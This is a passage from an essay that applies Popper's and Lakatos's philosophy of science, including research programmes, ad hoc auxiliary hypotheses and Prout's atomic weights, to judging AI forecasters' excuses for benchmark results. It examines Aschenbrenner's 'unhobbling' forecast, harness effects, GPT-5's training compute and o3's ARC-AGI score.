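This rule is too lenient in that it would have allowed Vulcan, which made Newton's theory more testable but didn't exist. Popper was also too strict in holding that scientists should reject a theory once a well-tested result contradicts it. Imre Lakatos, his colleague at the London School of Economics, thought this would have destroyed most good science. Lakatos (1978) points out in *The methodology of scientific research programmes* that when Newton published his theory of gravitation, everyone knew it could not properly explain the Moon's motion. The physicist Walter Kaufmann produced results against Einstein's relativity in the year it appeared.

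### Research programmes

In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) proposed judging a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. Each programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters have decided not to give up, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravity. When a prediction fails, they change the auxiliary hypotheses around the core, which Lakatos called the protective belt. They also have a rough plan for developing the belt, called the positive heuristic.

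Newton worked from such a plan. He began with a single point-like planet circling a fixed, point-like Sun, which he knew was wrong because his third law requires the Sun to move too. He then let both bodies move, added more planets, gave them size, made them spin and let them pull on one another. He foresaw most of these changes, so he learned little when an early version failed.

A research programme makes theoretical progress when each new version predicts something that the previous one did not. It makes empirical progress when some of those predictions come true. Lakatos required theoretical progress at every step but empirical progress only now and then. He imagined astronomers who explain a planet's odd path by a hidden planet, then explain their failure to see that planet by a cloud of dust, then send a satellite to look for the cloud. Each explanation gives them something new to look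 for. A programme degenerates if its changes predict nothing new, or if the new predictions keep failing.

Lakatos distinguished three faults that can make an auxiliary ad hoc. The benchmark examples in the table are invented.

| Fault | Lakatos's example | A similar excuse for a benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts nothing new | Redefining a term so that a counterexample no longer counts | "That wasn't real reasoning", with no account of what would be |
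| It makes new predictions, but none has come true | The Lorentz–FitzGerald contraction, the idea that objects shrink in their direction of motion | "The answers leaked, so the score will collapse on fresh questions", when it doesn't |
| Its predictions come true, but it has no place in the programme's plan | Max Planck's radiation formula of 1900, which Planck himself considered arbitrary | Blaming a bug in how one model reads numbers, correctly, when the case for short timelines never depended on such details |

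The last fault is the mildest, and an auxiliary hypothesis that has it may well be true. Planck's formula had it, and physicists still use the formula. But a research programme that survives only through unrelated auxiliary hypotheses gets little support from them, even if each one is correct.

### Prout and the weight of chlorine

In 1815 the English chemist William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's, but many measured weights were not. On Lakatos's account, Prout blamed impure samples, and his followers set out to purify them. Chlorine still came out at about 35.5, and in 1860 the Belgian chemist Jean Stas concluded that Prout's idea had no foundation. Jean Charles de Marignac accepted Stas's measurements but replied that imperfect methods might explain the differences from whole numbers. In 1886 William Crookes suggested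 that some atomic weights were averages, but his proposals for how the components might separate turned out to be wrong.

After 1910 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy developed the idea that atoms of one element can differ in weight but behave identically in chemical reactions. Ordinary chlorine contains roughly three atoms of weight 35 for every one of weight 37. The samples had been impure in a way that no chemical method could have revealed.

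Lakatos concludes that there was never any reason to eliminate Prout's programme. This seems generous, since the solution took about a century and came from research on something else. *The Duhem Problem*, a thesis chapter on Bayesian approaches, says that Prout was simply wrong. Each view is partly right. The weights of individual kinds of atom are close to whole numbers, as Prout's theory held, but its claim that heavier atoms are made of hydrogen is false.

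The chapter also describes a worse excuse for the same anomaly. Prout and Thomas Thomson adjusted measured weights to fit the theory, changing chlorine from 35.83 to 36, and attributed the difference to experimental error. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach defended this with a Bayesian calculation. They assigned prior probabilities of 0.9 to Prout's theory and 0.6 to the accuracy of the measurements, and the anomaly lowered these to 0.878 and 0.073. The calculation supports blaming the measurements, but it doesn't distinguish between adjusting a number and trying to purify the sample. Lakatos's standard favors trying to purify the sample, because only that could lead to a discovery.

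### Feyerabend's objection

Lakatos set no limit on how long a degenerating programme could take to recover. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that if calling a programme degenerating means scientists should leave it and funders should stop paying for it, the rule will end programmes that would have recovered. If it doesn't mean that, he argued, the label has no practical force, and scientists can continue any programme indefinitely.

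Lakatos replied that a philosopher's job is to appraise programmes, not to advise scientists. He thought people may stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit how badly it is doing, and that the scores of both sides "must be recorded and publicly displayed at all times". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no developed answer to the dilemma in his letters to Feyerabend and considers the problem open. Lakatos also blurred the distinction between appraisal and advice by writing that scientists can eliminate, or at least shelve, a programme once a rival explains progressively more.

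Appraising a theory can go badly wrong even when the appraisal comes with no advice. In 1974 Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ scores were degenerating compared with hereditary ones. In 1987 James Flynn showed that people were scoring far higher than their parents and grandparents had, which heredity could not explain. Anyone who appraises the two AI camps on a couple of years of results risks a similar mistake.

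Feyerabend's dilemma is less severe for forecasters than for scientists, who have to decide what to work on. A forecaster can move from 80% to 60% without abandoning anything, so an honest score is useful even if it never shows that anyone should quit. Feyerabend's objection still applies to a forecaster who admits to a string of failures but doesn't change the probability at all.

### What counts as new, and who gets the credit

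Lakatos at first counted a fact as novel only if nobody knew it already and no rival theory predicted it. On this definition, Einstein would get no credit for explaining the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades. Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, therefore proposed that a known fact should also count if the theory's hard core was not devised to explain it. The anomaly meets this condition because Einstein had been working on other problems. Lakatos accepted the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as an improvement, but says that some might call it ad hoc.

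The order of events matters when people can choose among many auxiliaries after seeing a result, as AI forecasters can, because one of them will nearly always fit. This is the reply to the objection that a fact either supports a theory or doesn't, whatever the order. A dated prediction removes the choice. It also avoids a difficulty with Zahar's version, which requires us to know what a theory's inventor was trying to explain.

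The prediction should also be one that the rival camp would not make. A forecaster who predicts that next year's models will score higher than this year's deserves little credit, because both camps expect that.

It is fairer to judge the track records of individual people and arguments than those of whole camps. PhilPapers' *Research programs* describes a programme as a sequence of theories that share a hard core, so Stas could give up on Prout's programme without changing what it claimed. The AI camps, however, are groups of people who share a conclusion, often for different reasons. If half of a camp blames the harness for a low score and the other half accepts the score, someone in the camp will be right. Crediting the whole camp would make any large and divided group look good at prediction.

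### How far this applies to timelines

A timeline is one person's probability distribution over dates, without the fixed core that a theory can have. Newtonians could treat the law of gravity as beyond question while they worked to explain the planets' motions, but a forecaster has to be willing to revise the probability of "AGI by 2030" in response to evidence.

A forecaster's date can keep moving without the forecaster making excuses. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year, provided it has not arrived already. Their median date is always about six and a half years away. If three years pass without AGI, the median moves three years later, even though they have changed no assumptions. But suppose one forecaster gave an 80% chance of AGI by a certain date and another gave 20%. If the date passes without AGI, the odds shift by a factor of four towards the second forecaster's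 view. The first forecaster may still be right that AGI is close, but explaining the delay doesn't undo that shift.

Forecasters also don't do the research, so they can't take credit for new discoveries as Newton's followers could. The short-timeline camp has something like a positive heuristic, because it can list the improvements developers plan to make and say what each should achieve. The long-timeline camp mostly predicts that something will remain missing, but it can still make progress by correctly predicting which tasks present methods won't solve.

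Neither camp is entitled to as much patience as astronomers showed Newton's theory. Dorling, quoted in *The Duhem Problem*, thought such patience was justified only if the theory was substantially more likely than not to be true and no plausible rival could readily explain the anomaly. Each AI camp faces a rival that often can readily explain the results that the camp has to explain away.

### Is AGI a degenerating programme?

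In 2026 a writer on an online forum argued that the changing definition of AGI is a sign of degeneration. According to the writer, AGI originally meant human-level intelligence across all cognitive domains, and the benchmark was the Turing test (whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation). Language models then passed informal versions of that test without being able to reason or plan reliably, so researchers proposed levels of capability instead. The writer accepts that this change was progressive, but thinks the later ones only made the standard easier to meet. By 2024 OpenAI was defining AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Two years later, an article in *Nature* argued that AI already had human-level intelligence, using a definition that left out autonomy and embodiment.

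The writer is right that redefining AGI to fit existing systems would be ad hoc. Someone who predicted a machine that could do nearly all intellectual work can't claim success because other people now use the word for less. But the history doesn't show one research programme retreating. OpenAI's charter defined AGI in almost the same words in 2018, so the definition can't have been a response to the disappointments of 2024. Dropping the Turing test after models passed it raised the bar, as did replacing solved benchmarks with harder ones. The definitions also come from different people, many of whom never held the earlier view. To show degeneration, the writer would need to find forecasters who changed their own definitions after a prediction failed and then counted it as a success.

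The writer also warns that sceptics' views become unfalsifiable if they dismiss every new ability without saying what evidence would count against them, and offers a third theory, that present systems can only rearrange what they have learned. The theory comes with five predictions, including that most business AI projects will keep failing however large the models become. The writer reports that all five have come true, but cites studies that were already available, so the predictions may be explanations of known results. The conditions the writer gives for abandoning the theory are more useful. One is that larger models alone bring the failure rate of business projects below about 30%, which the writer gives a 5% chance.

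### Five questions to ask of an excuse

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about any explanation for an AI result.

Was the auxiliary assumption stated before the result? This question follows Popper, who wanted scientists to commit themselves in advance. Lakatos would not require that, because Le Verrier and Adams proposed Neptune only after Uranus had departed from its predicted orbit. An assumption added afterwards can be correct, but it needs more support from the answers to the other questions.

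The auxiliary assumption used to rescue a theory should be testable separately from the theory. This follows from Popper's rule about testability and from Mayo's demand for evidence about the auxiliary that doesn't depend on confidence in the theory. Dethier adds in *How to do things with theory* that auxiliaries are often tools that need to be reliable for a particular job but need not be true. For example, Newton's and Christiaan Huygens's theories of gravity implied different shapes for the Earth, and investigators could compare them by measuring how long a pendulum had to be to keep the same time in different places. The formula they used was false because it ignored the width of the swing, but it was accurate enough for small swings, and Huygens told his experimenters to keep them small. Similarly, a benchmark can still be useful if a few of its answers have leaked.

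Whether a rescue succeeds depends on what its test found. Lakatos separated theoretical progress, where a revised theory makes a new prediction, from empirical progress, where the prediction is confirmed. The proposal that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was disturbing Mercury's orbit made only theoretical progress, because no such planet was found. If nobody has run the test, the excuse remains only a possibility, however plausible it sounds.

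A camp should apply the auxiliary to welcome results too. This test draws most on Duhem's logic, since a successful prediction needs the same assumptions as a failed one. In Dorling's Moon example, Laplace's apparent success should have raised astronomers' confidence from 0.6 to 0.964 that tides were not affecting the Earth's rotation, whereas the corrected calculation reduced it to 0.003. Forecasters can reasonably wait until a prediction fails before blaming an assumption, but they must then withdraw the credit from earlier successes that relied on it. A sceptic who rejects a high score because the answers were public should also stop citing rival models' low scores on the same test as precise measures of their ability.

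Lakatos's main question, as amended by Zahar to cover facts that were already known, is whether the excuse predicted anything new. A true excuse can fail this test. Suppose someone blames a high score on a website that hosted the answers, and a check confirms the leak. The excuse has passed that check, but it has explained only the result that prompted it. It leads to a discovery if the same person also predicts which other benchmarks are affected, and models do worse on fresh versions of those benchmarks but not of the rest.

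## The 2024 forecast that removing handicaps would unlock ability

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AGI could arrive by 2027. The first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, based part of this forecast on the elicitation gap, which people usually cite to excuse a particular low score. Aschenbrenner thought that existing models already had most of the raw intelligence they needed but were "hobbled in all sorts of dumb ways", and that developers would remove these handicaps one after another, a process he called unhobbling.

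### How the forecast adds up

His method was to count orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Training compute for leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, which is roughly a factor of three. Better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given result at about the same rate. Aschenbrenner multiplied the two to get effective compute, and on this scale multiplying means adding:

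| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019 to 2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |
| Unhobbling (no number) | From raw model to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

The trends alone would give four orders of magnitude in four years. His best guess was five, which requires two from algorithms and three from training compute. He thought three from compute was plausible but less likely than two, because it would take a computing cluster costing more than $100 billion.

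Leopold Aschenbrenner judged GPT-2 to be about as able as a preschooler and GPT-4 about as able as a smart high-school student. He reasoned that another jump of that size would probably take models past people with PhDs, and that "unhobbling" them, or removing their handicaps, would turn them from chatbots into something like remote colleagues. He called it "strikingly plausible" that models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027, but later in the chapter he made the stronger claim that "we are on course for AGI by 2027". If 2027 ends without such a system, that will count much more heavily against the stronger claim. He acknowledged that he might be wrong because developers could run out of training data, or because unhobbling might not go far enough and leave people with expert chatbots.

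Unhobbling has no number in the table because Aschenbrenner found it hard to put on the same scale, though he guessed that past gains from it were roughly similar in size to the others. The handicaps he listed were that models had no long-term memory, could hardly use a computer, mostly answered without thinking first, could manage only short exchanges, and knew nothing about the user's company or work.

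He expected large gains from giving models more time to think. He estimated that GPT-4 could coherently use only a few hundred tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), which he compared to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months. To convert this into training compute, he borrowed a result from the board game Hex, where 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play could replace one order of magnitude of training. At that rate, going from hundreds of tokens to millions would equal about three orders of magnitude more training. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach models to plan and correct their own errors.

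### A better score now or a better model later

Someone who calls a model hobbled may mean that it would score higher today with better prompts, better tools or more time. Anyone with access to the model can test for this elicitation gap by changing the set-up and running the test again. But they may instead mean that later models won't have the handicap, which is a forecast that rerunning today's model can't check.

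These claims have different implications for the original score. If a better prompt raises a model's score from 30% to 60%, the original score understated what the model could do. But if a model fails because it can't remember last week's work, the low score is accurate. A forecaster who expects next year's model to succeed because it will have a memory accepts that this year's model can't do the job. People confuse the two claims when they treat the fact that models keep improving as evidence that the current one is better than it looks.

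### Measuring the gains

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for improvements made after a model's main training, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which developers would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model with training compute C, without the improvement.
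2. Measure its performance p* with the improvement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach p* without it.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One of their examples is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. Google had trained versions of its PaLM model with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on the same amount of text, so their training compute was proportional to their size. On two sets of maths problems, chain-of-thought prompting improved the smaller model's results more than switching to the larger model did. The prompting was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of at least about 9 (540/62).

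When there is no suitable larger model, the calculation needs an assumption about how scores rise with compute. Davidson and colleagues looked at a method that checks each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. It added 8 percentage points on a maths test, while 200 times more training compute added 20. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the gain is 200^(8/20), or about 8. But if the extra compute had added only 10 points, the same 8-point improvement would have given a gain of 200^(8/10), or about 69. So a large figure may mean that the improvement is very good, or that more training compute hardly helps on that test.

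Most of the improvements in the survey had a gain above 5 on some benchmark, but the gains varied a lot between tasks. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a translator, had a gain above 20 on factual questions but showed no significant improvement in translation. A forecaster therefore can't add these gains to Aschenbrenner's total as though they applied to everything a model does.

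In an early experiment, METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI agents work on their own, measured two sources of improvement separately. METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks. The raw model solved 5%, and the version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and use tools solved 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and had the agent propose eight actions at each step and take the one that another model rated highest. These changes raised the score to 38%, but this increase of eight percentage points was not statistically significant.

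Aschenbrenner accurately cites this experiment as a rise from 5% to nearly 40% through unhobbling, but about three-quarters of the rise came from further training by OpenAI. The result supports the forecast that developers will keep improving models, but gives much less support to the idea that outsiders could get far more out of a finished model. METR drew a similar conclusion tentatively, since it had tried only some of the available techniques and couldn't retrain the model with full access.

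### What the newer measurements found

Elaborate prompts seem to matter less than they did. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compares three generations of models on 100 problems. Asking for step-by-step reasoning added 5 points for each of the two older models but only 2 for the newest, which rose from 97% to 99%. That smaller gain is weak evidence of a shrinking elicitation gap, because the newest model had only three problems left to gain. The request removed two of its three errors, a larger share than for either older model. A more elaborate prompt provides clearer evidence. It had worked best for the older models, but on the full set of 1,317 problems, the newest model scored 2.36 points lower with it than with the simple request.

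The harness can make a much bigger difference. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five recent models on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, after publishing the hypotheses in advance. Each model ran in three harnesses: a simple loop of reasoning and acting, one that plans before it acts, and one that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder tasks, the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points and GPT-5.5's by only 6. Starace had expected the gap to be smaller for more capable models, but Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from structure on those tasks.

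The 28-point gap excludes runs that a software fault spoiled, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simple loop also had different tools from the other two, and Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off to limit costs. Perhaps the structured harnesses supplied planning that the models would otherwise have done themselves.

METR found much smaller differences. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* had complained that METR's own harness was almost certainly worse than Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that METR never tested models in those products. In fact, METR had been testing models in them since April 2025. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a further test, in which METR resampled its results many times to compare the set-ups. Claude Code beat METR's plain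 loop for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat METR's harness for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. METR worried that Claude Code had run out of tokens, but quadrupling the budget to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result.

These findings are compatible, because the size of the gap depends on how much work the tester has already done. Starace used an unmodified baseline, whereas METR had been developing its harnesses for years. Starace also cites Pimpale and colleagues (2025), who found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a set of programming tasks with a low-effort set-up and 62.2% with a high-effort one. So blaming the set-up for a low score is more plausible when an outsider ran a quick test than when the testers specialise in getting high scores.

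It also affects trends. METR spent two or three weeks of engineering time tuning harnesses for two of the models in its original time-horizon study and less on the rest. If testers put more effort into newer models, some of the apparent progress comes from that extra effort. Ndzomga (2026), whom Starace also cites, tried 33 harnesses and found that changing them made absolute scores harder to predict but left the ranking of models stable. This is more reassuring for someone who wants to know which model is best than for someone extrapolating the scores to a date for AGI.

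### Which handicaps have gone

The first big gain from removing a handicap came in September 2024, three months after the essay, when OpenAI introduced o1, which reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI had trained it to do so partly through reinforcement learning, as Aschenbrenner had suggested. He had only just left the company, so he may have known what its researchers were trying.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the size of this gain in terms of training compute. Epoch fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's older models and used it to calculate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much, though o1 had probably used less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o. Across several tests and models, the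 estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with 10 in the middle. Epoch calls them highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which older model each reasoning model was built from.

Those figures also allow a rough check of the exchange rate from Hex. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens when it used extended thinking. At the Hex rate, that should be equivalent to 7 to 12 times more training compute. Epoch attributes about half of the overall gain, measured in orders of magnitude, to the thinking and half to the training, so if the total gain is tenfold, the thinking accounts for a factor of about 3. The estimates are too rough to show that the Hex rate is wrong for language models, but they don't support it either.

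About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Reasoning helped most in maths, where a computer can easily check answers during training, and did little for creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* similarly finds that progress sped up mainly in programming and maths. It sped up on three of the four measures, but not on WeirdML V2, where models get five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools. Epoch suggests that companies haven't trained their models for such conditions, but it also had only about a year of earlier data, too little to detect a modest change.

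The move from chatbots to agents has also happened, at least in programming. Claude Code and Codex search files, edit them and run the results without waiting for a person at each step. But Aschenbrenner's table of tokens was too optimistic. METR gave GPT-5 up to 16 million tokens for each task, which he would have equated with more than a year of work, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still charts the model's time horizon in hours. The comparison is loose because a token budget can include text that an agent only reads, but models that can use millions of tokens still cannot do months of work.

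Memory and what Aschenbrenner called onboarding are further behind. He hoped that a model could learn a job by reading a company's documents and messages, as a new employee does. Wiblin had seen no progress on this by December 2025. The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 that year came to include a narrower kind of memory, whether a model keeps its earlier reasoning as it works through a task. Aschenbrenner gave no separate dates for the handicaps, so none of them is strictly late. His deadline for a drop-in remote worker is the end of 2027.

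The forecast did worse on training compute, which had seemed the easiest quantity to predict. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year would have multiplied it by about 18 in two and a half years. But most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The largest training runs kept growing, but they didn't always produce the best models. Up to that point, better training methods and longer thinking had contributed more to progress, and larger training runs less, than Aschenbrenner's sum suggests.

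Efficiency gains may have made up some of the shortfall. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025, counting improvements made after the main training. Aschenbrenner had assumed a factor of 3, plus separate gains from unhobbling. But it is easier to match an existing level of ability than to surpass it. Davidson and colleagues describe a small model that gained about tenfold by imitating the answers of larger ones, and point out that this method can't improve the largest model.

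### The GPT-5 disappointment

Each full generation of GPT up to GPT-4 had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before, so people expected a great leap from GPT-5. It came out in August 2025 as a family of models with a router that decides which one should answer, and *Notes and updates on GPT-5* calls it more of a product release. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes headlines saying that scaling was dead. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* reports that people in Washington were rapidly deciding that AGI was no longer a worry. It calls this a misreading of a botched launch, since GPT-5's thinking versions were clearly the best available in their classes.

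Epoch AI published its explanation that September. Until about a year earlier, companies had typically used 100 times more compute on pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, than on the training that follows. New reasoning techniques then let them get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, a developer could cut its spending on pre-training from $200 million to $20 million and still spend $2 million on later training. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, and applying these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, which it had released earlier that year, would have taken more time, data and experiments. Epoch concluded that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. This counts only the final training run, and Epoch thinks the total including experiments was probably higher.

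Epoch was explaining a business decision, but short-timeline forecasters can use its account as an excuse. They can argue that GPT-5 couldn't be evidence that scaling had failed, because OpenAI hadn't tried scaling.

OpenAI had tried larger pre-training with GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. Josh You of Epoch, quoted by Transformer, believes that OpenAI considered it worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as a disaster. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, replies that GPT-4.5 was at least as good as predicted by the trend in scores across eight Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024. Both could be right, since ten times more pre-training may have produced the usual improvement while reasoning techniques produced a bigger one for much less money. That explanation defends the hypothesis that extending present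 methods will lead to AGI, but not a forecast that relies mainly on larger pre-training runs.

GPT-5 was on the trend of a capability index, so forecasters who had extrapolated that index had less to explain. The excuse matters mainly to those who had expected a leap because of the model's name.

Epoch also made a testable prediction that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, because companies couldn't keep expanding the later stages of training so cheaply. By one estimate, they were increasing the compute for those stages tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training compute in eight months, and each further increase would be expensive.

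GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scored 167. A return to much larger training runs could explain the rise, but so could continued improvements in reasoning techniques alone. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute, so the explanation that GPT-5 improved only modestly because of a shortage of compute remains unchecked. If GPT-6 Astra used less training compute than GPT-4.5, Epoch's forecast would have failed, and that explanation would be harder to defend.

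### Can unhobbling explain any failure?

A long-timeline sceptic can object that unhobbling can explain away any failure, because someone can always name a handicap and say that a later version won't have it. "It has no long-term memory" might explain why a model fails, or it might only restate that the model can't do jobs that need long-term memory. Aschenbrenner's calculation makes this problem worse, because he gave no number for unhobbling that could turn out to be wrong.

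The word "latent" is open to a similar complaint. He wrote of unlocking abilities that models already had, which sounds reasonable when a short prompt does it or when the extra training uses a hundredth of the original compute. But once companies spend as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, a sceptic can fairly say that the developers taught the model something new.

The best reply is that Aschenbrenner limited the excuse. He published five handicaps and a deadline, said what failure would look like, and wrote in an addendum that unhobblings "are likely finite". His forecast also depends little on whether an ability was latent or new, because it requires only that developers can add the ability soon with methods like those they already use. And testers can measure how much room for improvement is left in a finished model, as METR did. This reply works only for forecasters who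 keep to his five handicaps. If 2027 ends with fast, well-equipped agents that still can't do a researcher's job, blaming a sixth handicap would be a new assumption that needs its own evidence.

The five questions give different answers for the three explanations in this case:

| | Later models will lose this handicap | The tester's harness held the model back | OpenAI gave GPT-5 less training compute |
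|---|---|---|---|
| Was it stated before the result? | Yes, for the five handicaps that Aschenbrenner listed | Testers had long warned of it in general, but the complaint about Claude Code and Codex followed METR's scores | No, Epoch published it the month after the release |
| Can it be tested separately? | Only by waiting for later models | Yes, by running the same model in another harness | Yes, if OpenAI releases the figures or trains a comparable model with more compute |
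| What did the test find? | Models now think before answering and work as agents, but memory and onboarding lag | No significant gain over METR's harnesses, but up to 28 points between harnesses in Starace's test | Epoch's estimate supports the lower compute, but nobody has shown that more would have produced a leap |
| Does the camp apply it to welcome results too? | Yes, Aschenbrenner credits ChatGPT's success to unhobbling | Yes, the critic of METR credits harnesses with much of the recent practical progress | It can't yet, because crediting GPT-6 Astra's score to scaling would require knowing its compute |
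| Did it predict anything new? | Yes, that reinforcement learning would help models reason for longer, and it did | Yes, that Claude Code and Codex would do better than METR's harnesses, and they didn't | Yes, that GPT-6 would use more compute, which remains unchecked |

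## OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, December 2024

One handicap on Aschenbrenner's list was that models mostly answered without thinking first. In June 2024, the month he published the list, the AI researcher François Chollet was arguing that the ability to think before answering made up most of intelligence. He supported this with ARC-AGI, a benchmark on which language models did very badly. By December, OpenAI had a model, o3, that could score about as well on it as an average person.

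### What each side expected

Chollet, then at Google, released the benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple invented example, the first grid contains several outlines, and the second is the same except that every closed outline is solid red.

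Each task is supposed to have its own rule, so that memorising old answers doesn't help. The rules use only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object, which children have by about age four. He made 1,000 tasks by hand. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, co-author of the shuffled-alphabet study, gives the split as 400 tasks for training, 400 for public evaluation, 100 private and 100 semi-private. The semi-private tasks are for commercial models that run on their developers' own servers, so the developers could in principle see the questions.

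In June 2024, Chollet and Zapier co-founder Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, a contest with just over $1 million in prize money. On launch day, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet whether a language model might score 80% on the benchmark within a year (*Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*). Chollet was "pretty skeptical" and said he would want to know how the model did it, because a developer could train on millions of similar puzzles until some overlapped with the test. But if a model scored 80% without training that tried to anticipate the test, he said, we would "quite possibly" be on track for AGI. Knoop expected the benchmark to take years to solve.

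Patel also said his friends in the short-timeline camp agreed that larger models alone would not be enough. They thought models would also need test-time compute (computation spent while answering) and some reinforcement learning on their reasoning, and that developers could add both fairly easily within a couple of years. Chollet replied that this was "the very hard and unobvious part". So the two sides had made conflicting predictions about the same step before anyone knew the result.

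Patel found some of the friends' other explanations for low scores contrived. One was that models received each grid as a string of numbers and would do much better once developers trained them on images from the start. Chollet answered that the grids were small and that models could read them well enough after training on similar tasks. The December version of o3 worked only with text, so a lack of training on images wasn't what had held earlier models back.

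### The result

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes two runs on the 100 semi-private tasks:

| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts at each task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens for each task | about 335,000 | about 57 million |
| Estimated cost of each task | $26 | $4,560 |
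| Time for each task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The larger run used about 172 times as much computation and raised the score from 75.7% to 87.5%, roughly halving the failures. OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year, and Chollet estimated that the average person scores about 85%. The test had only 100 tasks, so small differences between scores mean little.

ARC Prize has revised its cost estimates twice. The current estimates use the $80 per million tokens that OpenAI later charged for o3-pro, so they approximate what a customer might have paid for the run, not what it cost OpenAI.

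Chollet wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3" and called it a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. He also wrote that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed on some very easy puzzles. Other members of the long-timeline camp were less impressed. They attributed the score to what it cost to achieve, OpenAI's use of ARC tasks in training, and what the benchmark measured.

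### Was the score too expensive to count?

Mitchell objected that solving the puzzles by "brute-force compute" defeated the purpose of the benchmark. She later thought "brute force" was the wrong term, since the model generates its attempts intelligently, but she kept the objection. ARC was based partly on the idea that a solver should not need much computation, but the larger run produced 57 million tokens to solve a puzzle that people find easy.

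As Mitchell understands it, o3 made its attempts in the larger run separately and then submitted the most common answer. Nobody told the model which attempts had succeeded, so it could not simply try answers until one worked. Voting works only if the correct grid turns up more often than any particular wrong one, and a model with no grasp of the rule would gain nothing from a thousand more attempts.

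A more practical version of the complaint was about price. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a task, so o3 cost five times as much in the smaller run and about 900 times as much in the larger one. Short-timeline commentators replied that costs would fall. Séb Krier, quoted in *o3 oh my*, a roundup of reactions to the announcement, pointed out that they had fallen for every earlier model. The roundup itself was more cautious about future gains, because OpenAI had got part of the improvement by spending over $1,000 on a task and could not multiply its spending like that many more times.

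Krier was right about the price. In 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 98% on ARC-AGI-1 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 a task. The score was ten points higher than that of o3's larger run, at about one nine-thousandth of the price and a tenth of what ARC Prize had paid people. The cost objection was accurate in December 2024, but within about a year and a half it no longer applied to these puzzles. The short-timeline camp gets little credit for predicting this, because Chollet also wrote in his analysis of o3 that the cost would probably fall "quite dramatically" within months or years.

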